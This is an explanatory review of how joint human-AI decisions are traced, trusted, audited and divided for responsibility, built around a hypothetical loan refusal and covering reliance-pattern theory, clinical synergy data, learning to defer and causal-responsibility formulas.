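# Tracing and trusting decisions made jointly by people and AI systems

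## What a joint decision is and what tracing and trusting it require

A joint decision is one to which at least one person and at least one artificial intelligence (AI) system contributed in a way that could have changed the outcome. Banks, hospitals, software firms and laboratories now make many such decisions. Usually an AI system proposes and a person approves, but the roles can be reversed, and several systems may work on a proposal before a person sees it. Tracing a joint decision means working out afterwards who and what contributed to it. Trusting one means judging how far to rely on it, usually before anyone knows whether it was right. Research on tracing and trust draws on computer science, the psychology of automation, public administration and law, which sometimes use the same words in different senses.

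### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, an applicant asks a bank for a loan and sends in payslips showing an income of 43,000 euros a year. A scoring model, a statistical program that estimates the chance of repayment, puts the application just below the bank's cut-off. The bank's rules still let a loan officer approve it. An agent, an AI system that takes steps towards a goal by calling tools or sending messages, reads the file and drafts a refusal that gives the applicant's income as 34,000 euros. The loan officer signs the letter and the bank sends it.

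The officer's signature may be a poor guide to who made the decision. Much depends on where the wrong figure came in. If the scoring model used 34,000, the error may have caused the refusal. If the model used 43,000 and the agent swapped the digits while drafting the letter, the score was sound and the letter misstates its basis, though the wrong figure may still have discouraged the officer from making an exception. It also matters whether the officer's screen showed the payslips, and whether she had the time and authority to send a draft back. If the bank expected a signature every twenty seconds and never accepted a returned draft, she could hardly have changed the outcome, and by the definition above the refusal was not a joint decision, even though she signed it.

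Whoever set the cut-off and whoever deployed this version of the agent were also involved, though less directly. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a similar invented case, in which a bank's AI assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was live, which instructions and settings it ran under, who approved its release and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. According to the paper, in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

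### The human-agent collectives programme

Computer scientists described much of this problem before today's language models existed. *Human-Agent Collectives* (Jennings, Moreau and colleagues, 2014) described systems in which people and software agents work closely together and pass control back and forth. Its main example was the aftermath of a natural disaster. Drones photograph an area on their own, then request a person's help with a tricky manoeuvre. Software proposes a plan, and the responders amend it until everyone agrees. The article named four research problems.

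Flexible autonomy is the problem of deciding who holds control at a given moment, including when software should override people. Agile teaming means forming and disbanding short-lived teams. The coordination algorithms of the time handled tens of participants and mostly assumed that all of them were programs. A disaster might involve hundreds or thousands of participants, many of them people who would rather stay with a team they know. Incentive engineering covers what makes participants join and do good work. The article contrasts two cases. In the Red Balloon Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the winning team rewarded people for finding balloons and for recruiting others. Essentially the same scheme drew very few volunteers to the MyHeartMap Challenge, which appealed mostly to people's wish to save heart attack patients.

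The last problem was creating an accountable information infrastructure, which means having some way to confirm and audit decisions that combine human judgement, software output, sensor data and reports from the public. Agile teaming matters little at a loan desk, where staff are stable and roles are fixed, but the other problems also arise there. The officer's power to overrule the agent is a question of autonomy, and a bonus for letters cleared per hour is a bad incentive if the bank wants her to check figures.

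The infrastructure was to be based on provenance. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards consortium W3C, defines this as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing, which a reader can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Jennings and colleagues divided provenance into what information a result derives from, which people or agents were responsible for it, and how they derived it. The figure of 34,000 euros, for example, came from a payslip. The agent that copied the number and the officer who let it stand were responsible for it, and the method was text extraction followed by drafting.

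Jennings and colleagues expected such records to have gaps. Earlier work on provenance had assumed a detailed record that describes an execution accurately and completely, which is reasonable when a program does all the work, but people's actions are harder to record. The bank's software can log when the officer clicked "sign", but it can't directly record whether she read the payslip first. Messages that arrive late or out of order leave further gaps, and a complete record may be too detailed for anyone to read. Jennings and colleagues suggested using probabilistic models to infer what had happened, and methods for collapsing common patterns into simpler ones. They also described the idea that provenance helps people decide what to trust as "folklore", because no principled method for using it this way yet suited these collectives. Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2016), in *A Disaster Response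 System based on Human-Agent Collectives*, later built a prototype, HAC-ER, that used the W3C standard to track information and decisions.

A provenance record in the W3C sense can be complete and still omit a disagreement. It may show that the agent wrote the letter and the officer approved it, but not that a colleague queried the income figure and gave up. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) calls for decision-level provenance, which also covers who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected an action, and on what evidence.

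### Trust and trustworthiness

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, treats trust as a psychological state of the person relying on a system, a willingness to delegate and to accept vulnerability. It treats trustworthiness as properties of the system, such as competence and reliability. A person can trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or distrust one that is.

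The standard account of how they should fit together is the older *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but doesn't fully determine. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and our loan officer may distrust the agent but sign anyway because of the queue.

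Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capability and leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after a navigation fault and the ship ran aground. Distrust falls short of the capability and leads to disuse. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust also varies in resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If the agent copies figures correctly from 99 in 100 typed payslips but only 80 in 100 handwritten ones, an officer's trust has poor resolution if they are almost equally confident in both. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. An officer might rightly trust the agent's grammar but not its arithmetic, or trust it less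 for a while after an update.

Trust can also match capability by luck. An officer who signs everything has the right level of trust if the agent happens to be excellent, but has no good reason for it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter condition from the literature on automation, that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The paper also points out a weakness in the evidence, which is that researchers often measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by counting how often people follow a machine's advice. At a loan desk with a quota, that rate could be close to 100 per cent and reveal almost nothing about anyone's attitude.

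### Traceability, audit, explanation and accountability

Ojewale and colleagues define traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and to link the outcome to design choices and responsible parties. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses a more demanding definition that also covers how and why a system was built. Both definitions go beyond provenance, which supplies the raw record. A bank could keep every score, draft and click, so that anyone with access could find the step at which 43,000 became 34,000. If nobody looks and the applicant has nowhere to complain, the bank has traceability without audit or accountability.

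An audit is an examination of records by someone other than the decision makers, to establish what happened and whether they followed the rules. It can go ahead even where traceability is poor. If auditors at the bank found only a score and a signed letter, they could not say where the wrong figure came from, but they could report that the bank had no evidence of the check its own rules required. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) notes that auditing standards rank asking people as a weak form of evidence and treat undocumented work as not done. An officer who opened the payslip but left no record of it therefore gets no credit for the check. Azarang, an independent researcher who studies how software firms release AI systems, also separates traceability from what he calls justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step, so a fully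 traceable refusal can still be unjustifiable.

An explanation is an account of why an outcome came about, in terms its audience can follow. The refusal letter explains to the applicant that an income of 34,000 euros is too low for the repayments. This explanation is clear but wrong, and the letter gives her no way to find out where the income figure came from. An explanation could cite the correct income and still mislead if the score had depended on something else.

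*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government, defines accountability as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor must also face possible consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because publication alone does not enable any particular forum to scrutinise it. If a regulator summons the loan officer, hears that she signed what the system gave her, and reprimands her, she has been held accountable. She has explained her own conduct, but nobody has traced the error or explained the score. Bovens's actors are individuals and organisations that can owe an account and suffer for a bad one. The drafting agent fits that description badly, so any obligation has to fall on the officer, the bank or a supplier.

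### Augmentation and synergy

Whether the bank should have an officer and a model working together at all is partly a question of accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, write H for the performance of the person alone, AI for the machine alone and HAI for the two combined. Then

- augmentation of the person means HAI > H;
- synergy means HAI > max(H, AI).

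*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) defines synergy for yes-or-no judgements as a final decision F that is more likely to match the truth X than either the person's separate judgement H or the machine's separate judgement A: Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X). The paper builds its theory on reliance patterns, which sort cases by whether the person's first judgement, the machine's advice and the final decision were each right.

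Suppose officers alone judge 70 of 100 applications correctly, the model alone 82, and officers using the model 78. That is augmentation without synergy: the officers gained eight correct decisions from the model, and the bank lost four by keeping them in the loop. It might still want them there so that someone can answer for a refusal. (Lending is an awkward place to measure this, because a bank never sees whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.)

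Most studies leave out the machine-alone condition, so they cannot detect the loss of four. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, an automated pooling of experiments on generative AI, collected 1,955 comparisons between joint work and the person alone. Only 171 of these also allowed a comparison with the machine alone. Their 2024 definition of "negative synergy" is doing worse than both parties, but *AutoAnalysis* uses the term for doing worse than the better one. The 78 in the example is negative synergy only in the *AutoAnalysis* sense.

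### What changed between 2014 and 2026

The agents of 2014 mostly planned routes, allocated tasks or combined reports. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, describe today's agents as language models that can use tools, keep lasting memory, plan over many steps and correct themselves. Harm can then arise from a combination of parts that each passed inspection. In the loan case, the drafting agent might hand the payslips to a second agent, which calls a document reader that misreads a smudged digit. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), older systems had a bounded moment of decision that a log could capture, but here the decision emerges from a whole chain of delegation, so there is no single point at which to record it.

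The records have also changed, which partly offsets the difficulty. Modern agents take instructions and report to one another in ordinary language. Luthra and colleagues ran X-ray experiments at a synchrotron, a large source of intense X-rays, with one scientist giving high-level direction to a team of agents, and they kept every message. Such a transcript includes proposals, objections and corrections that a conventional log of actions and outputs would miss. It also eases the 2014 worry about capturing human activity, because it includes whatever the scientist typed, though not what she thought or said aloud to a colleague. A fluently written reason may still differ from what produced the action.

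The evidence on joint decisions is of several kinds, which answer different questions about a case like the loan.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Formal theory | Under what conditions could officer and model together beat either alone, and how might one divide responsibility for a bad refusal? |
| Working recording systems | Can software capture who proposed, altered and approved the letter, at a bearable cost? |
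| Audits of real logs | How much of the decision can an outsider reconstruct from what the system kept? |
| Controlled experiments | Do recorded reasons match the real ones, and what makes people follow or reject a machine's advice? |
| Pooled studies | Across many experiments, does joint work beat the person, the machine or both? |
| Field trials | Does a given division of labour hold up with real staff and a real workload? |
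| Accident and court records | After actual harm, whom did investigators and judges hold responsible, and which records did they have to go on? |

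## Theory: when a joint decision is better than either party's alone

Suppose a bank's loan officers and its scoring model each judge 80 of 100 applications correctly when working alone. If the bank settles each case by choosing one of the two answers, it can get anywhere from 60 to 100 right. Both extremes require that the officers and the model never err on the same application, which means they disagree on 40. The bank gets all 100 right if it chooses the correct answer in every disagreement, and only 60 if it always chooses the wrong one. Individual accuracy is therefore a poor guide to joint accuracy, so theorists have looked instead at which cases each party gets wrong and whose answer prevails when they disagree.

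### Reliance patterns

*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) introduced reliance patterns to measure how far a machine's advice dominates the people who receive it. Each pattern has three digits, which show whether the person's first judgement, the machine's advice and the final decision, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). In pattern 101 the person was right, the machine was wrong, and the person kept the right answer. In October 2026 Campagner and colleagues used the patterns to work out when synergy occurs, and counted how often each pattern appeared in seven clinical datasets. These are the counts for two of the datasets.

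| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, final decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Person rejected correct advice | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Person accepted a correction | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Person gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Person rejected wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
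| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both right, final decision right | 947 | 6,464 |

The framework covers yes-or-no judgements and makes no assumption about how the person reaches the final decision. For example, a doctor may overrule the machine for a reason that can't be expressed as a formula. Having three or more possible answers complicates the analysis because the joint decision can then be one that neither party proposed, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out.

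Three conditions do most of the work in the theory:

- Agreement: when person and machine give the same answer, that answer is the final decision. Patterns 001 and 110 never occur.
- Human Correction: 101 is more frequent than 010. When the final decision sides with the person against the machine, it is right more often than wrong.
- Algorithmic Correction: 011 is more frequent than 100. When the final decision sides with the machine against the person, it is right more often than wrong.

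According to Theorem 1 of the paper, given Agreement, synergy occurs exactly when both Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction hold. Whether it occurs depends only on Human Correction if the machine is the more accurate party, and only on Algorithmic Correction if the person is more accurate.

People do sometimes abandon an answer that the machine has just confirmed, so the paper also gives a version without Agreement, Theorem 4. Anyone can derive it by subtraction. The final decision is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the machine is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Patterns 011 and 111 appear in both lists and cancel, which leaves 001 + 101 to set against 010 + 110. Doing the same for the person and rearranging gives:

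- the final decision beats the machine when 101 − 010 > 110 − 001;
- the final decision beats the person when 011 − 100 > 110 − 001.

Synergy requires both inequalities to hold. Under Agreement, their right-hand sides are zero and Theorem 1 follows. Theorem 4 restates the definition of synergy in terms of counts, so no data could contradict it. It also doesn't help predict synergy, since anyone who has the counts could compare the accuracies directly. It is useful for diagnosis because it locates the disagreements in which a team gained or lost correct answers.

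### Seven clinical data sets

In the knee MRI study, radiologists classified lesions first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The radiologists alone were right in 76% of cases, the machine in 80% and the final decisions in 77%, so the advice produced augmentation without synergy. Algorithmic Correction held, by 46 to 21, but Human Correction failed, by 202 to 238. Applying Theorem 4 to the counts shows that the radiologists gained 15 correct answers by seeing the advice but finished 46 short of what the machine would have scored alone.

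In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips with a real AI tool. Human Correction held by 954 to 251 and Algorithmic Correction by 827 to 540. The final decisions had an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the endoscopists alone and 0.73 for the AI alone.

The endoscopists had less opportunity than the radiologists to benefit from working with the AI, though the radiologists used little of theirs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures the overlap between two parties' errors by a covariance, which is the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. In the MRI data, both parties were wrong 83 times, against an expected 73. In the colorectal data, both were wrong 1,371 times, about double the expected 663. An arbiter who always picked the right side in a disagreement would have been right on 95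 per cent of the knee MRIs but only 87 per cent of the colon clips.

Synergy appeared in three of the seven sets. The last two columns below, calculated from the paper's counts, cover only cases where the person's first judgement differed from the advice.

| Data set | AI | Person alone | Machine alone | Final | Correct advice accepted | Own correct view kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 16% | 91% |
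| Heart traces (ECG) | simulated | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | simulated | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | simulated | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | simulated | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 34% | 78% |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 81% | 90% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | real | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 77% | 64% |

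In all four failures, the machine was more accurate than the staff, and Human Correction did not hold. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". On their account, a strong machine can discourage people from correcting it, so its errors remain.

The counts suggest a different cause. In each of the four failures, staff rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it. The radiologists kept their own view in 440 of 507 disagreements. They accepted very few of the machine's errors, keeping their own answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the machine was wrong. They fell short because they rejected 238 correct suggestions. Had they accepted 47 more of those and changed nothing else, they would have beaten the machine. An earlier analysis by the same group is consistent with this explanation. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026)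 compared the odds of rejecting correct advice with the odds of accepting it and found a ratio of 6.94 for MRI, where 1 would mean an even balance.

If staff never change their minds, pattern 101 contains every case that only the person got right, and pattern 010 contains every case that only the machine got right. When the machine is more accurate than the person, the second group is larger, so Human Correction must fail even if no one has become less vigilant.

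All four failures also involved simulated AI, while both studies of real tools showed synergy. Simulated AI may make errors on different cases than a real system would, but seven data sets are too few to separate this from the other differences between the studies. The counts also pool many judgements by the same people, so a gain as small as the one for ulcerative colitis (about 1.6 percentage points) deserves caution. The MRI counts add up to 1,548, but the paper describes 12 radiologists reading 120 cases each, which would give 1,440.

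### Appropriate reliance

Much of the literature aims at appropriate reliance, which roughly means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing ways to score it. Ten of the studies used what the review calls the traditional view, which counts reliance as appropriate whenever the final decision is right. This measure is the same as final accuracy, so it gives credit for the 947 MRI cases in which the radiologist was right from the start and may have ignored the AI.

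Another ten studies used only disagreements in which one party was right. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance from a case where the first judgement and the advice coincide. This approach yields two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out as formulas. In digits they are:

- relative AI reliance = 011 / (010 + 011);
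- relative self-reliance = 101 / (100 + 101).

These are the last two columns of the table above. The remaining two studies used the dominance view, which names each of the eight patterns and sorts them by whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental.

Campagner and colleagues formally define appropriate reliance as 011 > 010 and 101 > 100, which means both ratios exceed one half. Appropriate reliance does not guarantee synergy. In a hypothetical set of 140 disagreements, the machine is right 100 times and the officers 40. The officers accept 60 of the machine's 100 correct suggestions and keep 30 of their own 40 correct answers, so they meet both conditions. They end with 90 correct decisions, but the machine alone would have made 100. Synergy can also occur without appropriate reliance. The endoscopists grading ulcerative colitis accepted only a third of the correct advice that contradicted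 them, yet they still did better with the AI than either did alone, because they were usually right when they kept their own answer.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue against judging reliance by whether the advice turned out right, since a person who follows a 90 per cent reliable machine has not necessarily made a mistake when it errs. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the machine's answer when it differs from their own, and the appropriate level as the one a perfectly rational decision-maker would show with the same information. They split shortfalls into reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

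For the radiologists, the reliance level was 13 per cent (67 of 507), though the machine was right in 56 per cent of the disagreements. They chose with some skill, since 69 per cent of the advice they followed was right. This suggests their main problem was relying on the machine too little overall, and telling them how accurate it was might have helped more than training them to spot its errors. Splitting the loss fully would require estimating what a rational reader could have inferred from each scan.

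### The no-free-lunch theorem

A bank might use a fixed formula instead of leaving the choice to the loan officer. The officer and the model would each estimate the probability that the applicant will repay, and the bank would approve the loan if the average were above 50 per cent. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that formulas of this kind do not guarantee better decisions than either party would make alone, even when both parties' probabilities closely match how often applicants repay.

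The forecasters are calibrated, meaning that of the applicants to whom a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of repaying, 70 per cent repay. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the forecasters' probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. A strategy is reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate forecaster on any population of cases. It is non-collaborative if it always follows the same forecaster, except perhaps in cases where another is completely certain. The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

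The proof constructs populations on which a given rule fails. A small example, adapted to lending, has 34 applications. In each row, the officer's forecast is lower for half of the applications and the model's is lower for the other half.

| Applications | Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 80% | none repay |
| 4 | 40% | 100% | all repay |
| 24 | 80% | 100% | all repay |

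Both parties are calibrated. For example, the officer gives 40 per cent to five applicants, of whom two repay, and 80 per cent to fifteen, of whom twelve repay. Each party alone gets 29 of the 34 right. Averaging gets 28, because it turns 40 and 80 into 60 and approves all six applicants who will default. Following whichever party is more confident also gets 28. Each forecast is sound by itself, but neither is enough to tell how likely an applicant is to repay when one party gives 40 and the other gives 80.

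The exception is when one party is certain. If the bank follows the officer except where the model is 100 per cent sure, it gets 31 right, because a calibrated forecaster who is certain is never wrong. Peng and colleagues see this as a workable division of labour, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to stop obvious mistakes. Being 95 per cent sure is not enough, because a party that is right in 95 per cent of such cases overall may be right less often in those where the other party disagrees.

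A bank that had kept both parties' past forecasts and the outcomes could do better still. It would notice that applicants with one forecast of 40 and one of 80 never repay, refuse them, and get all 34 right. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires either joint data like this or independent judgements from the two parties, which nobody can assume when both study the same file.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of synergy across all possible populations, but synergy is still possible in any particular one. It applies even to rules that use each party's confidence in each case. Campagner and colleagues therefore overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that synergy is generally impossible, and understate it when they limit it to rules that use only the parties' overall accuracy. The theorem concerns the number of correct yes-or-no decisions. If the bank cared instead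 about the squared error of its forecasts, averaging the two parties' forecasts would never do worse than the less accurate party. Most experiments find no synergy, and Peng and colleagues suggest that human bias may be only part of the reason, because unbiased people would face the same problem.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked what a rational person can do without knowing how good the machine is. In their model the person and the machine each observe the truth plus some noise. The person knows how their own estimates relate to the truth and to the machine's, but can put only a lower limit δ on the covariance between the machine's estimate and the truth. Write γ for the largest covariance the person thinks possible between the two parties' errors, and n for the share of noise in the variance of the person's own estimates. Using the machine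 is then sure to help if and only if

γ < δ × n.

If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough for the joint decision to be better. If they are positively correlated, the machine must be more accurate or the person less accurate. For example, with n = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, γ must stay below 0.2.

Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, a 2025 language model. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Asking the model to reason against the obvious view lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34 respectively, the latter being the only negative correlation that any prompt produced. Even with that negative correlation, combining the forecasts cut the error by only about 6 per cent compared with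 the best use of the human forecasts alone. When errors are positively correlated, a gain is no longer guaranteed but is still possible, and the endoscopists did gain although their errors overlapped heavily.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer uses joint data to decide who handles each case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) gave a model the option of answering PASS, which hands the case to a person. Earlier systems with this option passed whenever the model's confidence was low. Madras and colleagues argued that the decision to pass should also depend on who receives the case. If a model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, and the doctor is worse, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. Passing can also be unfair if the person is biased against some group.

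Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, stated the best possible rule for minimising errors. Let x be what the model can see of the case, Y the true answer and M the person's answer. The model should defer when

Pr(M = Y | x) ≥ the largest of Pr(Y = y | x) over all possible answers y.

The model should pass a case to the person when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. Suppose 100 loan files come in three kinds.

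| Kind of file | Number | Model right | Officer right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed payslips | 60 | 95% | 90% | model |
| Handwritten payslips | 20 | 65% | 80% | officer |
| Irregular income | 20 | 60% | 55% | model |

The model alone would get 82 right and the officer alone 81. Under the rule, together they get 57 + 16 + 12 = 85. If the model instead passed on every file on which it was less than 70 per cent sure, it would also hand over the irregular incomes, and the total would be 84. If an officer's time has a price, the bank can subtract it from the officer's side of the comparison. With several officers, according to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), the best rule is to pass the file to the officer most likely to be right, unless the model is at least as likely to be right.

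To learn the deferral rule, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give. Training rewards the correct answer on every example and also rewards "defer" on examples the person got right, so it needs past cases that record both the correct answer and the person's decision. Training the model and the deferral rule together also helps when the model is simple, because the model can specialise in the cases people find hard instead of being mediocre at everything.

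A deferral system, unlike the radiologists, never has to reconcile two answers, because only one party answers each case. The machine contributes to a deferred case by deciding to hand it over, so a record that omitted this decision would make the result look like the officer's work alone.

The rule assumes that the person's reliability stays constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule depend on the person's recent performance, so that a tired reader gets fewer cases. This rule outperformed standard deferral in tests with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time.

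Once a system is running, however, it learns how good the person is only from the cases it passes to them. In the loan example, the bank would stop learning how well officers read typed payslips, and would not notice if they became better at it than the model. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses the same problem and adds that the feedback may arrive late.

### What the log must contain

Suppose the hospital had logged the machine's advice and the final diagnosis for each knee but not the radiologist's first judgement. The eight counts would be reduced to four. An auditor who knew the true diagnoses could still find that the final decisions were less accurate than the machine, but she could not tell whether the advice had helped or harmed the radiologists. The 993 cases in which advice and final diagnosis were both right would combine 46 in which the radiologist accepted a correction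 with 947 in which the radiologist was already right. A separate test of radiologists working unaided could supply their average accuracy, but not Human Correction, Algorithmic Correction or either reliance ratio, which depend on the first judgement in each case.

When a person's first judgement is recorded matters as much as whether it is recorded. People tend to lean towards a machine's answer once they have seen it, so a "first judgement" recorded afterwards may already reflect the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. Ordinary workflows seldom require this. At the loan desk, the officer sees the agent's draft refusal before forming a view, so even a complete log would not contain the officer's independent first judgement.

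Making staff answer first takes time and changes the process being measured. Cabitza and Campagner compared different ways of ordering human and machine judgement in MRI, X-ray, endoscopy and ECG work, and found that none was best in all of them. A bank could have officers judge only a random sample of files before the draft appears. If the sample included files the model would normally handle alone, it would also show how officers perform on cases that a deferral system never sends them. The sample would still lack true answers for refused applicants.

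Even a complete set of patterns does not prove that the advice caused a change of mind. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists and the machine initially agreed 8,008 times, but in 418 of those cases the final diagnosis was different. The advice matched the endoscopists' first diagnosis, so a second look at the clip probably caused the change. Some of the 827 apparent corrections by the machine may also have come from a second look. To separate the effect of the advice from that of looking again, researchers would need a comparison group that takes a second look without advice.

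## Theory: how responsibility for a joint outcome can be divided

Suppose the bank kept a complete log of the refused loan, which shows that the agent changed an income of 43,000 euros to 34,000, that the loan officer never opened the payslips, and that she signed the letter eleven seconds after it appeared on her screen. Suppose also that the bank would have lent the money if the figure had been right. An auditor could reconstruct every step and still not know how much of the wrongful refusal to attribute to the officer, the agent or the manager who set her quota.

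Responsibility is hard to divide partly because the word has several senses. Causal responsibility is how much difference a party's conduct made to the outcome, and a machine can have it as well as a person. Blame also depends on what the party knew or should have known. Legal liability is a duty to pay damages or suffer a penalty, and the law sometimes places it on people who are not to blame, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

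### Degree of responsibility

Under the simplest test of causation, an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The bank sends a refusal only if the agent drafts it and the officer signs it, so the faulty draft and the signature were both causes. The test fails if the bank instead requires approval from only one of two officers, and both approve. The letter would have gone out with just one approval, so the test counts neither approval as a cause.

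Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the same problem in an election won by 11 votes to 0, where no single vote mattered. They build on a definition of actual causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl, under which an act is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other circumstances. (Further conditions limit which changes count.) If five of the eleven voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote would have been decisive, so all eleven votes are causes. The degree of responsibility is then

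1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the act becomes decisive. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

| Case | k | Degree of each |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the winner, 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Vote for the winner, 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| Draft and signature, both necessary | 0 | 1 |
| Two approvals, either sufficient | 1 | 1/2 |

The degrees for the draft and the signature add up to 2, not 1, so a court could not use them directly as shares of the damages.

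Degrees of responsibility also depend on how the analyst models the events. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. A crude model that records only the two throws gives each a degree of 1/2. A finer model that records which rock hit the bottle gives Billy 0. It gives Suzy 1, or 1/2 if the analyst excludes the case in which Billy throws and misses. If the bank's software releases a letter on the first approval, the second approval is like Billy's rock, and an auditor needs timestamps to tell which officer was responsible.

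*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that the degree of responsibility ignores how many ways a party had of changing the outcome. Suppose two checking agents also see each letter, and the bank corrects a mistake only if the officer and at least one agent object. If all three stay silent, each gets 1/2, because each would have needed one other party to object as well. But no mistake could be corrected without the officer, while either agent could have taken the other's place. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties might act. It gives the officer 2/3 and each agent 1/6.

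*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. Whether the other party is a machine also influences people's judgments, but the formula leaves this out. In four studies with 1,801 participants, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a person more responsible for a morally serious mistake when that person's partner was an AI than when it was another human.

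### Blame

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected to have, given what it believed before acting. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

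Suppose the loan officer believed that 1 draft in 100 contained an error that would cause a wrongful refusal. Her signature would be decisive only in that one case, so her degree of blame is 0.01. If she had opened the payslips, she would have known that this draft was wrong, and based on that knowledge her degree of blame is 1. The formula doesn't specify which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used what a person actually believed, what they should have believed and what they believed afterwards.

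The definitions also leave out a party's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter morally. An officer who knowingly signed a false draft out of spite would have the same degree of blame as one who did so under threat of dismissal.

### The person's share of the information

The degree of responsibility concerns a single event. A bank designing a workflow may want to know how much its officers contribute on average. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this with entropy, written H, which is the uncertainty about a result. A yes-or-no result that is evenly split has an entropy of 1 bit. If Z is the action taken, the person's share is

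Resp(Z) = H(Z | everything the automation observed, computed and chose) / H(Z).

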